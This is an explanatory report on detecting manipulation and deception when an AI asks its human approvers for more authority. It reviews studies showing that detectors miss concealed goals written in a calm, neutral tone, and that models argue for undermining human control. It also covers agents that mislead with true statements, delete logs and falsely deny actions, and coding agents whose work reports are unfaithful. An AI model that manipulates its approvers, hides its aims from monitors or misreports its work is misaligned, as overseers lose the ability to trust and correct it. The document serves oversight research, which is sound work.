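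AI judges can do this task, since the two labellers were general-purpose language models working from written instructions, and people mostly agreed with them. The labellers checked each reply sentence by sentence for one that used the disclosed situation to sway the reader, whereas the untrained judges answered a single question about the whole reply. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash are also not the strongest models their makers offer. The 62% is a fair estimate for a cheap model with a short prompt, and a better model with more detailed instructions would probably score higher.

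Including the customer's message improved accuracy by much more than four percentage points in the cases that depend on it. Jiang and colleagues took pushing replies, swapped the disclosed sentence in the customer's message for its opposite, and had the labellers judge the pair again. Where the label changed, a detector given only the reply could do no better than chance, since the reply was identical both times. A detector given both messages got 96% right. Most of the swapped conversations read unnaturally, but accuracy was still 94% on those that did not. The logistics company's screener should therefore check what the finance director wrote as well as the AI's answer, because "You can stop thinking about this tonight" is courteous if he has already decided but may pressure him if he has just said he is exhausted.

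The encoder made more mistakes with the customers who most needed protection. On the open-source models' replies, it missed 28.6% of exploitative pushes aimed at customers short of money, compared with 10.4% of those aimed at customers who said money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because a sympathetic reply also mentions the customer's trouble, and so uses most of the same words as an exploitative one. They recommend a lower threshold or a human check whenever a customer has disclosed distress or money worries.

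Leaving one of the 12 domains out of training lowered the detector's AUROC by only 0.2 points, and the detector did no worse on closed models absent from its training data than on open ones. AUROC fell by 3.2 points when another model paraphrased the replies and avoided giveaway phrases such as "since you" and "given your". That model had no feedback from the detector to help it find wording that would pass. Unfamiliar ways of phrasing the customer's disclosure lowered AUROC by 6.2 points.

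New vulnerabilities were a bigger problem. A detector trained on three of the four disclosures and tested on the fourth scored 73%, compared with 84% for one trained on the same number of replies covering all four. This is probably because assistants use different tactics for different vulnerabilities, so learning to spot one tactic does little to help a detector spot another. For example, assistants offer anxious customers relief from worry, but tell customers who are short of money that the expensive option will actually save them money.

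### Hidden goals

Detectors could easily tell whether a business's goal lay behind an assistant's push when the assistant did not try to hide it. Encoders trained and tested on replies written under the plain instruction scored 94.9% AUROC. When the assistant was told to hide the goal, the same detectors fell to 61% on replies from open-source models and 53% on replies from closed ones. The two human annotators did little better, correctly judging 56% and 66% of a sample of 50 such replies.

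The detector's score depended heavily on how the assistant hid the goal. The detector scored 88% when the assistant was told to write like a caring friend, but 48%, slightly worse than guessing, when the assistant was told to give only plain facts in a calm, neutral tone. This is worrying for approval requests because a well-designed request should also be a calm summary of the facts.

Training on a mix of instruction styles raised the score from 53% to 84% and lowered scores on the other styles by less than two points. But the mix had to include hidden goals in some form, because adding the policy and points versions without any left the score at about 60%. A detector trained on the plain instruction and the caring-friend and plain-facts styles scored 82% on the neutral-adviser style, which it had not seen, so training on some ways of hiding a goal does help with detecting others.

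Detectors separated exploitative pushes from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 89% to 90% even when the assistant concealed its goal. Concealment reduced how often the open-source assistants pushed, from 54.1% of replies to 26.2%. If a screener can recognize an unfair argument without knowing why the AI made it, the company can act on the argument and leave the motive to an investigation.

### What happens when exploitation is uncommon

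In most of these tests, half the replies were positive examples, which makes detectors easier to compare but is unrealistic. Jiang and colleagues therefore also ran the detectors on all the open-source replies written with no goal or under the plain instruction, of which 9.1% were exploitative pushes. The best detector had an AUROC of 94%, but at the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, it caught only 67% of the exploitative replies, and about one in three of its flags was wrong (65% precision).

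A precision-recall curve shows this trade-off by plotting the precision of the flags against the share of exploitative replies caught at every threshold. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls, and random guessing would score 9.1% here. The encoders that saw both messages scored 67% to 69%, which is far better than guessing but lower than the AUROC of 94% might suggest. Precision would be lower if manipulative messages were rarer than one in eleven, as they may well be among approval requests.

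### Other datasets

ChatbotManip is much smaller, with 553 conversations reviewed by seven annotators, but it comes closer to the situation of an AI that is only trying to get approval. The annotators saw manipulation in 84% of the conversations in which the model was told to use a manipulative tactic, 10% of those in which it was told to help, and 75% of those in which it was told only to be persuasive. Gaslighting was the most common tactic in this last group, but the annotators agreed poorly on it, so the exact breakdown of tactics is doubtful. The 75% figure still suggests that a company shouldn't tell its AI to be persuasive when it asks for approval.

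Contro and colleagues scored their detectors mainly by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector both catches most of the positives and raises few false alarms. Averaged over all the labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro with no training scored 0.62, and a small trained model scored 0.61. Gemini did much better at detecting whether a conversation contained any manipulation at all, catching 96% of the manipulative conversations with a precision of 87%. This was partly because about two thirds of the conversations were manipulative, by the published figures, so a detector that flagged every conversation would have had a precision of about 67%. Contro and colleagues think that none of the detectors is ready for real oversight, because they would raise too many false alarms in a large volume of ordinary conversations.

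Training helped much less in ChatbotManip than in Jiang and colleagues' study. Large untrained models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best in the 2026 version of the paper, according to *AI oversight*, a publications page from Civic and Responsible AI, the group behind ChatbotManip. In another of the group's studies, on spotting covert sales tactics, GPT-4 with a few worked examples was 86% accurate and a compact trained model 79%. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. Jiang and colleagues had 5,252 training replies for separating exploitative from ordinary pushes. When they cut these to 824, their encoder's AUROC fell to between 60% and 66%, about what the better untrained judges scored. A company with a few hundred labelled requests should therefore start with an AI judge.

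Identifying the specific tactic is much harder than detecting manipulation. On ChatbotManip, Gemini's F1 was 0.91 for manipulation in general, but for individual tactics it ranged from 0.46 for emotional blackmail to 0.64 for peer pressure. *SELF-PERCEPT* reports that no prompting method scored above 0.16 on the film dialogues for denial, evasion, feigned innocence or rationalization. An approver who sees a flag that reads "possible guilt trip" should take the possibility of manipulation seriously but be more skeptical about the named tactic.

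*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models as judges on 401 examples of harmful replies, sorted by type of harm. The judges did best on physical harm, with an average accuracy of 84%, and worst on what the dataset calls autonomy harm, at 71%. This category covers undermining someone's agency by deception or coercive persuasion, so it is the closest to manipulation in an approval request. Agreement among the experts who labelled the examples was reasonable, at 0.68. The models judged only the harmful reply in each example, not the safe alternative, so the test gives no false alarm rate, and a judge that called everything unsafe would have looked very good at spotting harm.

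CogManip measures how manipulative models are. Yue and colleagues gave 13 models a hidden objective and had them write out their strategy before each reply, hidden from the simulated user. The AI judge, GPT-4o, read both the strategy and the reply, which gave it a large advantage over any ordinary screener. Two of the three strategies it scored highest across 13,000 conversations were hiding an intention behind apparent agreement and posing as neutral, and it is hard to see how anyone could identify those reliably from the reply alone. The judge's prompt also favoured finding manipulation. Its instructions were to score even one superfluous sympathetic sentence if there was a plan behind it, and they included the line "Do not give 0 lightly!"

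People who scored 1,680 of the same conversations agreed with the judge only moderately. After an adjustment for how generous each person's scores were, the correlation was 0.459, so the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in theirs. This seems to show only that the two sets of scores partly reflect the same things, though Yue and colleagues consider it strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The people also differed a good deal from one another, with some giving totals anywhere from 0 to 120 out of 150.

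### From customers to approvers

In all of these chatbot studies, people were getting advice or company for themselves. Courtroom exchanges are perhaps closer to an approval request, since people there argue openly for a decision, but the speakers are human. No one seems to have published a test of a manipulation detector on requests that an AI sends to approvers. Research on approval has concentrated on other problems. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for example, is about designing approval around an action's consequences. The error rates of a screener for the logistics company are therefore unknown, and the figures from customer chats can only suggest where it would have trouble.

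The change of subject would probably matter least. If a detector can do without examples from insurance or travel, it can probably handle freight. The approvers' vulnerabilities are a more serious problem, because they differ from those in the training data. The head of operations is unlikely to tell the AI that she has nobody to talk to, but she might mention that the board blamed her for last quarter's delays, or that she is signing things between meetings. Jiang and colleagues' detectors lost 11 points on a vulnerability they had not seen, even though it was still a customer's and much like the others, so the loss could be larger with approvers.

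Approval requests are also harder to screen than a chatbot's replies in general. A detector looking for exploitative pushes can rule out most replies because they don't push for anything, but every approval request pushes for approval. The detector therefore has to separate unfair pushes from fair ones, which was the hardest of the three tasks. This could be harder still in long exchanges. Jiang and colleagues' conversations consist of one message and one reply, while an approval request may run to several rounds of questions and answers, with the pressure spread thinly across them.

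The company could make its own training data by the same method. It could have several models write requests for authority, telling some to get approval by any means and others to set out the case neutrally, and pair each request with questions from an approver who mentions being rushed or says she has all afternoon. People who know the freight business would have to label the results, since others might not recognize an irrelevant deadline. Jiang and colleagues' figures suggest the company would need several thousand examples. Its archive of past requests would be too small for training, but it probably contains little manipulation, which would make it useful for measuring false alarms before any approver sees a flag.

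## Whether flagged wording is what changes decisions

A detector of manipulative wording helps the logistics company only if that wording gets bad requests approved. Researchers distinguish a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative cues, from its efficacy, which is how much its messages change what people believe or do. A screener checks only the text, so it measures propensity, but efficacy is the greater danger to the approvers. A clumsy guilt trip wrongs the finance director, but the company loses nothing if he ignores it. A calm paragraph that persuades him to stop reviewing $5 million contracts could cost the company a lot of money.

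The distinction would hardly matter if messages with more cues reliably changed more minds. The experiments so far suggest that the link is weak.

### A hidden goal, with and without the cues

The largest test is by Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then gave their opinion again.

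About a third of the participants learned by talking to a model that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side but was told not to invent facts or deceive. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative cues. The rest read cards, which also favoured one side. Afterwards participants could use their bonus payment to act on their opinion, for instance by donating part of it to a campaign group or staking it on the investment they had chosen. The researchers had made up the groups and the funds, but participants learned this only at the end.

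An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for the eight cues, which include guilt, fear and false urgency. The definitions are narrower than the names. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates a danger or makes one up, so the true story about the late insulin delivery should not be flagged.

On clear examples labelled by outside academics, the judge was 94.8% accurate and caught 93.8% of the cues. On a harder set, made up largely of borderline replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against two human labellers was only 57.3%. Experts who looked at some of these cases agreed with the judge more than with the lay labellers, but that agreement was only 0.15, barely above chance. The cue counts are therefore reliable only for blatant cases and are rough estimates otherwise.

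Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many of the people who started on the other side switched to the one the model or the cards favoured.

| Topic | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
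| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy, more than tripling the rate of cues made no significant difference to how many people switched, or to any of the other three outcomes. The three-point gap in switching has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect from the extra cues. But the model with only a hidden goal had already outperformed the cards by 14 points. Some of that advantage may come from conversation itself, since cards can't answer questions.

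The instruction to use cues made a difference elsewhere. On investments, 49% of people who already leaned the model's way became much more committed, compared with 42% without the instruction, and on supplements it produced clearly more switches. It's hard to say whether the cues were responsible, because Akbulut and colleagues counted them only in the policy conversations, the only ones for which they had validated the judge. People also rated the supplement adviser as less knowledgeable and less helpful when it had only the hidden goal, so it may just have been worse at conversation. The researchers suspect that the model's safety training on health made it stick closely to its instructions.

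The researchers also looked at cues one at a time. People were less likely to adopt the model's position if their conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if the model had maligned other people or cast doubt on their sources of information. These correlations are exploratory. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. A model may also appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make the appeal look ineffective even if it helped a little.

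If the pattern holds, though, it is a problem for a screener tuned to emotional language. Such a screener would catch the logistics AI's plea about its hurt feelings, but might pass a remark that the company's lawyers find fault with every contract they see. The remark is probably more dangerous than the plea, because it discredits the people who know about the AI's drafting mistakes.

### When there is a right answer

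A smaller experiment is closer to approval decisions because its participants could make a mistake, whereas a change of opinion about public policy isn't necessarily one. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. GPT-4o either tried to help, had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, or had that goal and a list of established manipulation tactics.

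People switched to a harmful purchase in 28.3% of cases with the helpful adviser, 61.4% with the hidden goal, and 59.6% with both the hidden goal and the list of tactics. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two conditions.) The emotional decisions followed the same pattern, at 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%.

The adviser with the list of tactics did no more damage than the adviser with only the goal, though people noticed signs of an ulterior motive more often. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of the people who faced the listed tactics mentioned such signs without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the goal.

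Sabour and colleagues correctly conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. But this doesn't show that tactics are useless, because the model that wasn't given the list of tactics was still free to manipulate in any way. It was even instructed to consider the person's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, and GPT-4o had probably learned the tactics already.

The AI rarely chose the tactics on the list that are easiest to flag. In conversations about purchases, 3% of its replies used urgency and 2.4% used guilt. It more often tried to make the person feel good (29.8%) or diverted attention from something (23.1%), and a pleasant reply that changes the subject contains very little for a screener to detect.

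Some cues probably do change decisions. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study with 120 participants, found that manipulative framing changed what people did, and that appeals to authority had the strongest effect and took the longest to wear off. Authority isn't among the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted. A screener that used their list could flag a claim that the board expects both signatures by Friday only if it classed the claim as false urgency or pressure to conform.

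A flag is therefore better evidence about the sender than about the danger of the message. If the AI starts inventing deadlines, the company has learned something important about the AI, even if nobody was fooled. But a missing flag is only weak evidence that a request is safe to approve, since a model with a hidden goal can change people's minds with few manipulative cues.

### What developers test before release

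Developers could in principle tell the company how persuasive or manipulative their models are, but their tests measure different things. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for instance, one model tries to get another to donate money. This measures how well the attempt works, but on a simulated target.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models try to persuade, rather than whether they succeed. In its Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), one model is told to argue for a statement, a second plays the person being persuaded, and a third judges whether each of the first model's messages is an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions to incitement to violence, and 100 of them are about undermining human control of AI. Most of the models tested argued for nearly all of those 100. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's reasoning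 models refused some of them.

The model that judged the attempts agreed with people 84% of the time on whether a message was an attempt, but it could not judge how strong an attempt was. When Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at a random strength from a 100-point scale, the judge's ratings were no more accurate than chance and clustered around a few values such as 85. The company should be wary of a screener that gives a request "85 out of 100 for persuasive pressure". The score may help to rank messages, but it has to be checked against what people do before it is treated as a measure of persuasive force.

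The research group FAR.AI, which led the work, told the developers its findings. According to its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the next versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made far fewer attempts to persuade on harmful topics. The improvement did not last for all three developers. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most extreme statements, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly all of them.

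Even the two better models refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control, up from about zero. Undermining human control is the topic closest to an AI asking for more authority, and these models would usually still argue for it if told to. The test did not measure whether they would do so unprompted.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people, similar to the later, larger one by Akbulut and colleagues. It measured both how often the model used manipulative cues (propensity) and how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to manipulate, but its efficacy was not significantly higher. Google concluded that the model was not near the level that would call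 for extra safeguards.

Kowal and colleagues object that the experiment was too small to support this. On one measure, whether participants changed sides, Gemini 3 Pro's estimated effect was more than double its predecessor's, but the error bars were so wide that the difference was not significant. They think the most likely explanation is that the new model really was more persuasive. They are right that a null result from such noisy data is not reassuring. But the doubling could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the extra cues came with extra influence.

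Google set the level in question for itself. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines this threshold as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and assesses it mainly on efficacy, which seems the right choice. But it classes manipulation as misuse, in which people use a model to manipulate other people. A separate threshold covers a model's ability to get round basic oversight by stealth. An AI that openly asks its own overseers for authority, and argues for it unfairly, doesn't clearly fall under either threshold.

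Other developers also test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it as a dual-use capability, alongside cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) of Google DeepMind says the company will next look at how a model's abilities as an agent affect manipulation, which would bring its tests closer to approval requests.

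For now, the company can't infer much from a model's published manipulation score. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios across six settings, from negotiations to work as an agent, and ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each setting. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting was almost useless for predicting its rank in another.

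The causes also differed. Instructions and incentives mattered most when models had a reason to misstate what they would do later, while task difficulty mattered most when they had a reason to misstate a fact. A model requesting standing authority can have both reasons, because it makes promises about future contracts and claims about past ones.

Stronger models may also tend to manipulate more, since Yue and colleagues found that the four models with the highest manipulation scores were all among the five strongest on a public leaderboard. But the other top-five model, GPT-5.4, was not in the high-scoring group, which suggests that training can prevent this.

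### How to test a screener directly

None of these studies included a screener. To find out whether screening prevents bad approvals, researchers would have to randomly assign approvers to screened or unscreened requests and count the mistakes in each group. They could take most of what they need for this from the existing experiments.

Each request needs a right answer, which the researchers would fix in advance, as Sabour and colleagues did. They could, for example, write a file on each request containing everything a careful approver would want to know. Half the files would contain a good reason to refuse, such as the lawyers' findings about the drafting mistakes. Approvers could open the file or rely on the AI's message.

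An AI would write the requests under one of three instructions: present the case neutrally, get approval, or get approval using listed cues. It would also answer the approvers' questions. Approvers would earn a bonus for correct decisions, to give them a reason to be careful.

Three groups of approvers would be better than two. One would see no flags, one would see the screener's flags, and one would see the same number of flags placed at random. The third group is useful because any warning might make people read more carefully. If random flags worked as well as the screener's, the company could save the cost of a screener.

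The main outcome would be the share of bad requests that approvers accept. The share of good requests they refuse matters too, because a screener that made approvers so wary that they refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

The screener should also run on the requests that the unscreened group sees, without showing approvers its flags. The researchers could then check whether the requests it flags are the ones that approvers wrongly accept. Suppose that approvers without a screener wrongly accept 40 of 100 bad requests, and that the screener flags 60 of the 100. If flagged and unflagged requests are equally persuasive, the flagged ones account for 24 of the 40 mistakes. Even if approvers refused every flagged request, 16 mistakes would remain.

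Now suppose that the flagged requests are crude and fool people only 30% of the time, while the other 40 fool people 55% of the time. The flagged requests then account for 18 mistakes and the unflagged ones for 22. The screener's miss rate is still 40%, but 22 mistakes remain instead of 16. A miss rate counts every manipulative message equally, so it understates the share of mistakes that remain if the missed messages are the more persuasive ones.

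This comparison would still not prove that the cues cause the mistakes, since requests with cues may differ in other ways. To test whether they do, researchers could write pairs of requests with the same facts and proposal, include a manipulative sentence in only one version, and give each approver one of the two at random. If both versions led to the same number of wrong approvals, the sentence made no difference.

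A trial like this needs a lot of people. With the usual standards, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of decisions on bad requests that each group needs is about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of wrong approvals without and with the screener. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% takes about 350 decisions per group, and a fall from 40% to 35% takes nearly 1,500. Each person could judge several requests, but one person's decisions resemble each other, so ten decisions from one approver are worth less than one decision from each of ten.

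The logistics company has only two approvers, so it can't run this alone. A screener vendor or a group of companies that use the same screener could. They should recruit people whose job is to approve spending, from the countries where the screener will be used. Akbulut and colleagues found that results from one topic did not predict results from another, and that participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on almost every comparison.

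## Detecting deception in a request

The wording of a message can reveal a guilt trip but not whether a date is false. Software could look for a style typical of lies, but a language model can change its style. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and a language model reword deceptive statements to fool a classifier. The model changed the text more than people did, and its reworded statements showed almost only signs of truthfulness.

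To detect deception, a screener needs evidence besides the message. It can use the company's records, the AI's messages to other people, its answers to new questions, or the model's internal activity.

### Four kinds of deception

In the logistics request, the AI would be making a false statement if it cited a deadline that doesn't exist. It would be misleading the approver with a true statement if it wrote that two carriers withdrew their offers while contracts waited for a signature, when both had withdrawn because they were short of trucks. Leaving out its drafting mistakes would be an omission. It would be giving a false account of its reasons if it said it wanted the authority in order to speed up shipments but wanted it for something else.

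Researchers have mostly studied false statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks for deception by language models. All 50 tested for fabrication, nine tested for omission, and only three touched on statements that are true but misleading. Omission is hard to test for because someone has to specify what the model should have said, and misleading truths are hard because someone has to judge what a reader would infer from them.

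This is an unfortunate gap, because models under pressure often mislead people without saying anything false. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had AI agents divide tasks on behalf of four employees in a simulated company. Two of the employees had said in private messages that they wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed people. Their agents had instructions to keep private matters private but no instructions to lie, and another agent kept asking them for reasons.

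Of the 135 agents from open-weight models that tried to avoid the colleague, 41 made false claims, 66 misled the others using only true statements, and 28 did neither. Most of the false claims were built on facts, such as real past work, and only 8 of the 41 were outright inventions. This was a single scenario with an unusually sympathetic reason for secrecy, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

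### Checking claims against records

The simplest check splits the request into separate claims, finds the records relevant to each one, and compares the claims with those records. Suppose the logistics request makes five claims.

| Claim | Where to look | What the record can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts waited nine days for a signature last quarter | Timestamps from the signing service | All of it, once the AI says whether nine days is an average |
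| Two carriers withdrew their offers in the meantime | The carriers' emails | That they withdrew, but perhaps not why |
| Bidding opens on Monday and offers lapse after 24 hours | The carriers' bidding terms | All of it |
| Standing authority will save $400,000 a year | Past contracts and prices | The figures behind the forecast, but not the forecast |
| The AI wants the authority only to keep shipments on time | Nowhere | Nothing |

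The best evidence on this kind of check comes from software development, where people also rely on an AI's summary of work they haven't watched. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real users and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

They then built a detector from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which read each report alongside the work log and had guidance on common kinds of false claim. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The guided detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the claims that the log supported. If such errors were independent, a request with five honest claims would have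 about an 11% chance of at least one false flag.

These figures cover only claims that could be checked against the logs. In another part of the study, Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records did not show the state of the work. Business requests probably contain more uncheckable claims, since they depend more on forecasts and motives.

A record also has to be about the same thing as the claim it supports. One agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the successful health check was for the previous version of the software. A screener that accepted any successful health check would have passed the claim. Similarly, the logistics AI could support its nine-day claim with genuine timestamps from the wrong quarter.

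The screener doesn't need access to the model for this check, but it needs records that the sender can't alter. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which agents ran planted code. In most of their final reports, the agents didn't mention the security problem, and in some they falsely denied that the code had run. Some agents deleted or overwrote the file that would have shown it had run, but separate file-system logs still had the evidence. The logistics AI writes some of the company's records when it books freight and reorders stock, so the signing service's timestamps and the carriers' emails are better evidence than a spreadsheet the AI maintains.

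### Comparing messages to different approvers

The AI may write to each approver and answer their questions separately. A screener that collects these messages can look for contradictions. If the AI tells the head of operations that lawyers will still check unusual contracts, and tells the finance director that the company can stop paying for legal checks, at least one of them has been misinformed. The screener can flag both messages without knowing which is false.

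*Trilemma* includes a case that this would catch. An agent posted a false claim in the team's channel, noticed the error immediately, and considered correcting it. It left the claim up because it was useful and admitted this only to the employee it worked for, so the deception would have been clear to anyone who had read both messages.

But a sender can have good reasons to tell people different things. Five agents in the same experiment mentioned the harassment or a threat to quit, mostly in private messages to the manager. Whether or not they should have told her, it was sensible to keep the details out of a channel that the harasser read. An honest logistics AI might also tell the head of operations more about delays and the finance director more about costs. The screener should therefore look for contradictions and important facts that only one approver received, and ignore differences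 in emphasis.

This check requires every message the AI sends about the decision, including side notes, but it doesn't require knowing which claims are true. It misses falsehoods told to both approvers and risks that the AI mentions to neither. No one seems to have measured how well it works on approval requests. The company could get much of the benefit with less effort by making the AI write to both approvers in one shared thread.

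### Questioning the AI in a fresh session

The screener can also question a second copy of the AI that has the same files but hasn't seen the conversation. It might ask how long the carriers' offers stay open, without mentioning the request. If the copy answers a month, someone should recheck the request's deadline.

Unstable answers are more likely to be wrong. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) repeatedly asked 16 models questions, both as written and with an irrelevant sentence in front, and measured how much the answers shifted. Stability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 92% on arithmetic word problems but only 60% on high-school statistics. However, this is a test for mistakes, and it would miss a model that sticks to a false story because that model's answers are stable.

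Asking "are you sure?" may achieve nothing. In one set-up in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a model changed all of the selected unsupported claims when given evidence that settled the matter, and none when given a reply with no information. It makes more sense to show the AI the carriers' terms and ask whether it still stands by the deadline.

A fresh session can expose a lie if the motive was present only in the original session. Taraz and colleagues gave an agent an appointment that clashed with a meeting its user wanted to avoid. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol used the appointment as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs, presenting it as fixed. In a control experiment where the user did not want to avoid anyone, agents usually offered to move the appointment. The logistics company could likewise ask a copy of the AI with nothing at stake whether a deadline is negotiable. But a copy will share any motive the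 AI acquired in training.

Asking the AI outright about its motives is less useful. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that consistent answers are normally good evidence of what a model believes, but not if the model is keeping up a lie. Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked an ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have. It confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, depending on the behaviour. Two newer Qwen models from Alibaba confessed on at most 2.5%.

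Even a sincere answer may not give the real reason. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to identify which parts of a text had determined their decisions. Larger models did this more accurately, but one way of prompting them made their explanations more like a person's and less faithful to the decision. If the finance director asks the AI why it is requesting the authority, he'll get a reason that sounds good, and he should check it like any other claim.

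### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations from honest and dishonest replies to score new ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations. Probes take little compute to run, but they need access to the model's internals. A company that rents its AI from a developer usually doesn't have that access, so the logistics company would have to ask its supplier to run the probe or switch to a model whose weights it can download.

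In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that linear probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using scores for fragments of text instead of whole replies. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test.

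Probes also detected unfamiliar kinds of deception less reliably. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios using a small Llama model. Its AUROC was 87% when a simulated trader answered a follow-up question about insider trading, 71% on the trader's report to its boss, and 61% when a model deliberately underperformed on a test. Probes trained on each of these situations scored 87% to 95%, so the activations contained the information, but the role-play probe had learned to use the wrong features.

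Probes that detect lies can transfer almost perfectly across languages when researchers tell the model to lie. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers without error in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But an approver needs to know about lies that the AI tells without being told to, and examples of those are much harder to collect.

### Finding a model that is really lying

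To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of known lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, explain that these are hard to get because a model may say something false out of habit, as an opossum plays dead, without aiming to change anyone's beliefs. It may also think it is writing fiction. In a standard honesty test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the role of a secret-service agent hiding a security breach from the president. The model described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would.

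A prompt can even change what a model believes. The same researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. If the model has accepted the new identity, "I am Qwen" is a mistake, not a lie. These problems make a good score on role-play weak evidence that a detector would catch an AI that misleads its approvers for reasons of its own, but they don't show that detectors fail.

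One alternative is to train a model, known as a model organism, to have a secret and deny it. But the model may have learned only to recite the denial. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own and looked for the hidden belief in each model's written reasoning. They trained some, for example, to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, such a model would reason that the user was female and choose the feminine verb form.

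The detectors did well on ordinary models prompted to lie, but much worse on these trained models. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of the 2025 type | 85% | 52% | 75% |
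| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 75% |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 62% |

The AUROC figures suggest that the two probes still picked up a useful signal, but a threshold set on ordinary replies didn't suit these models. An AI judge that could read the models' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. That comparison favours the judge, because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

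Newer probes do better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained theirs on up to about 153,000 conversations, and the more elaborate ones read many words and several layers at once. They tested whether the probes could tell false denials of a hidden goal from honest ones in eight model organisms, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% on five, 81% and 83% on the two with secrets about gender, and 63% on a model that underperformed at maths. A screener that reads only text could not make this distinction, because the same denial can be false from one model and true from another.

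A simpler method worked about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. This method needs access to those probabilities, but not to the activations.

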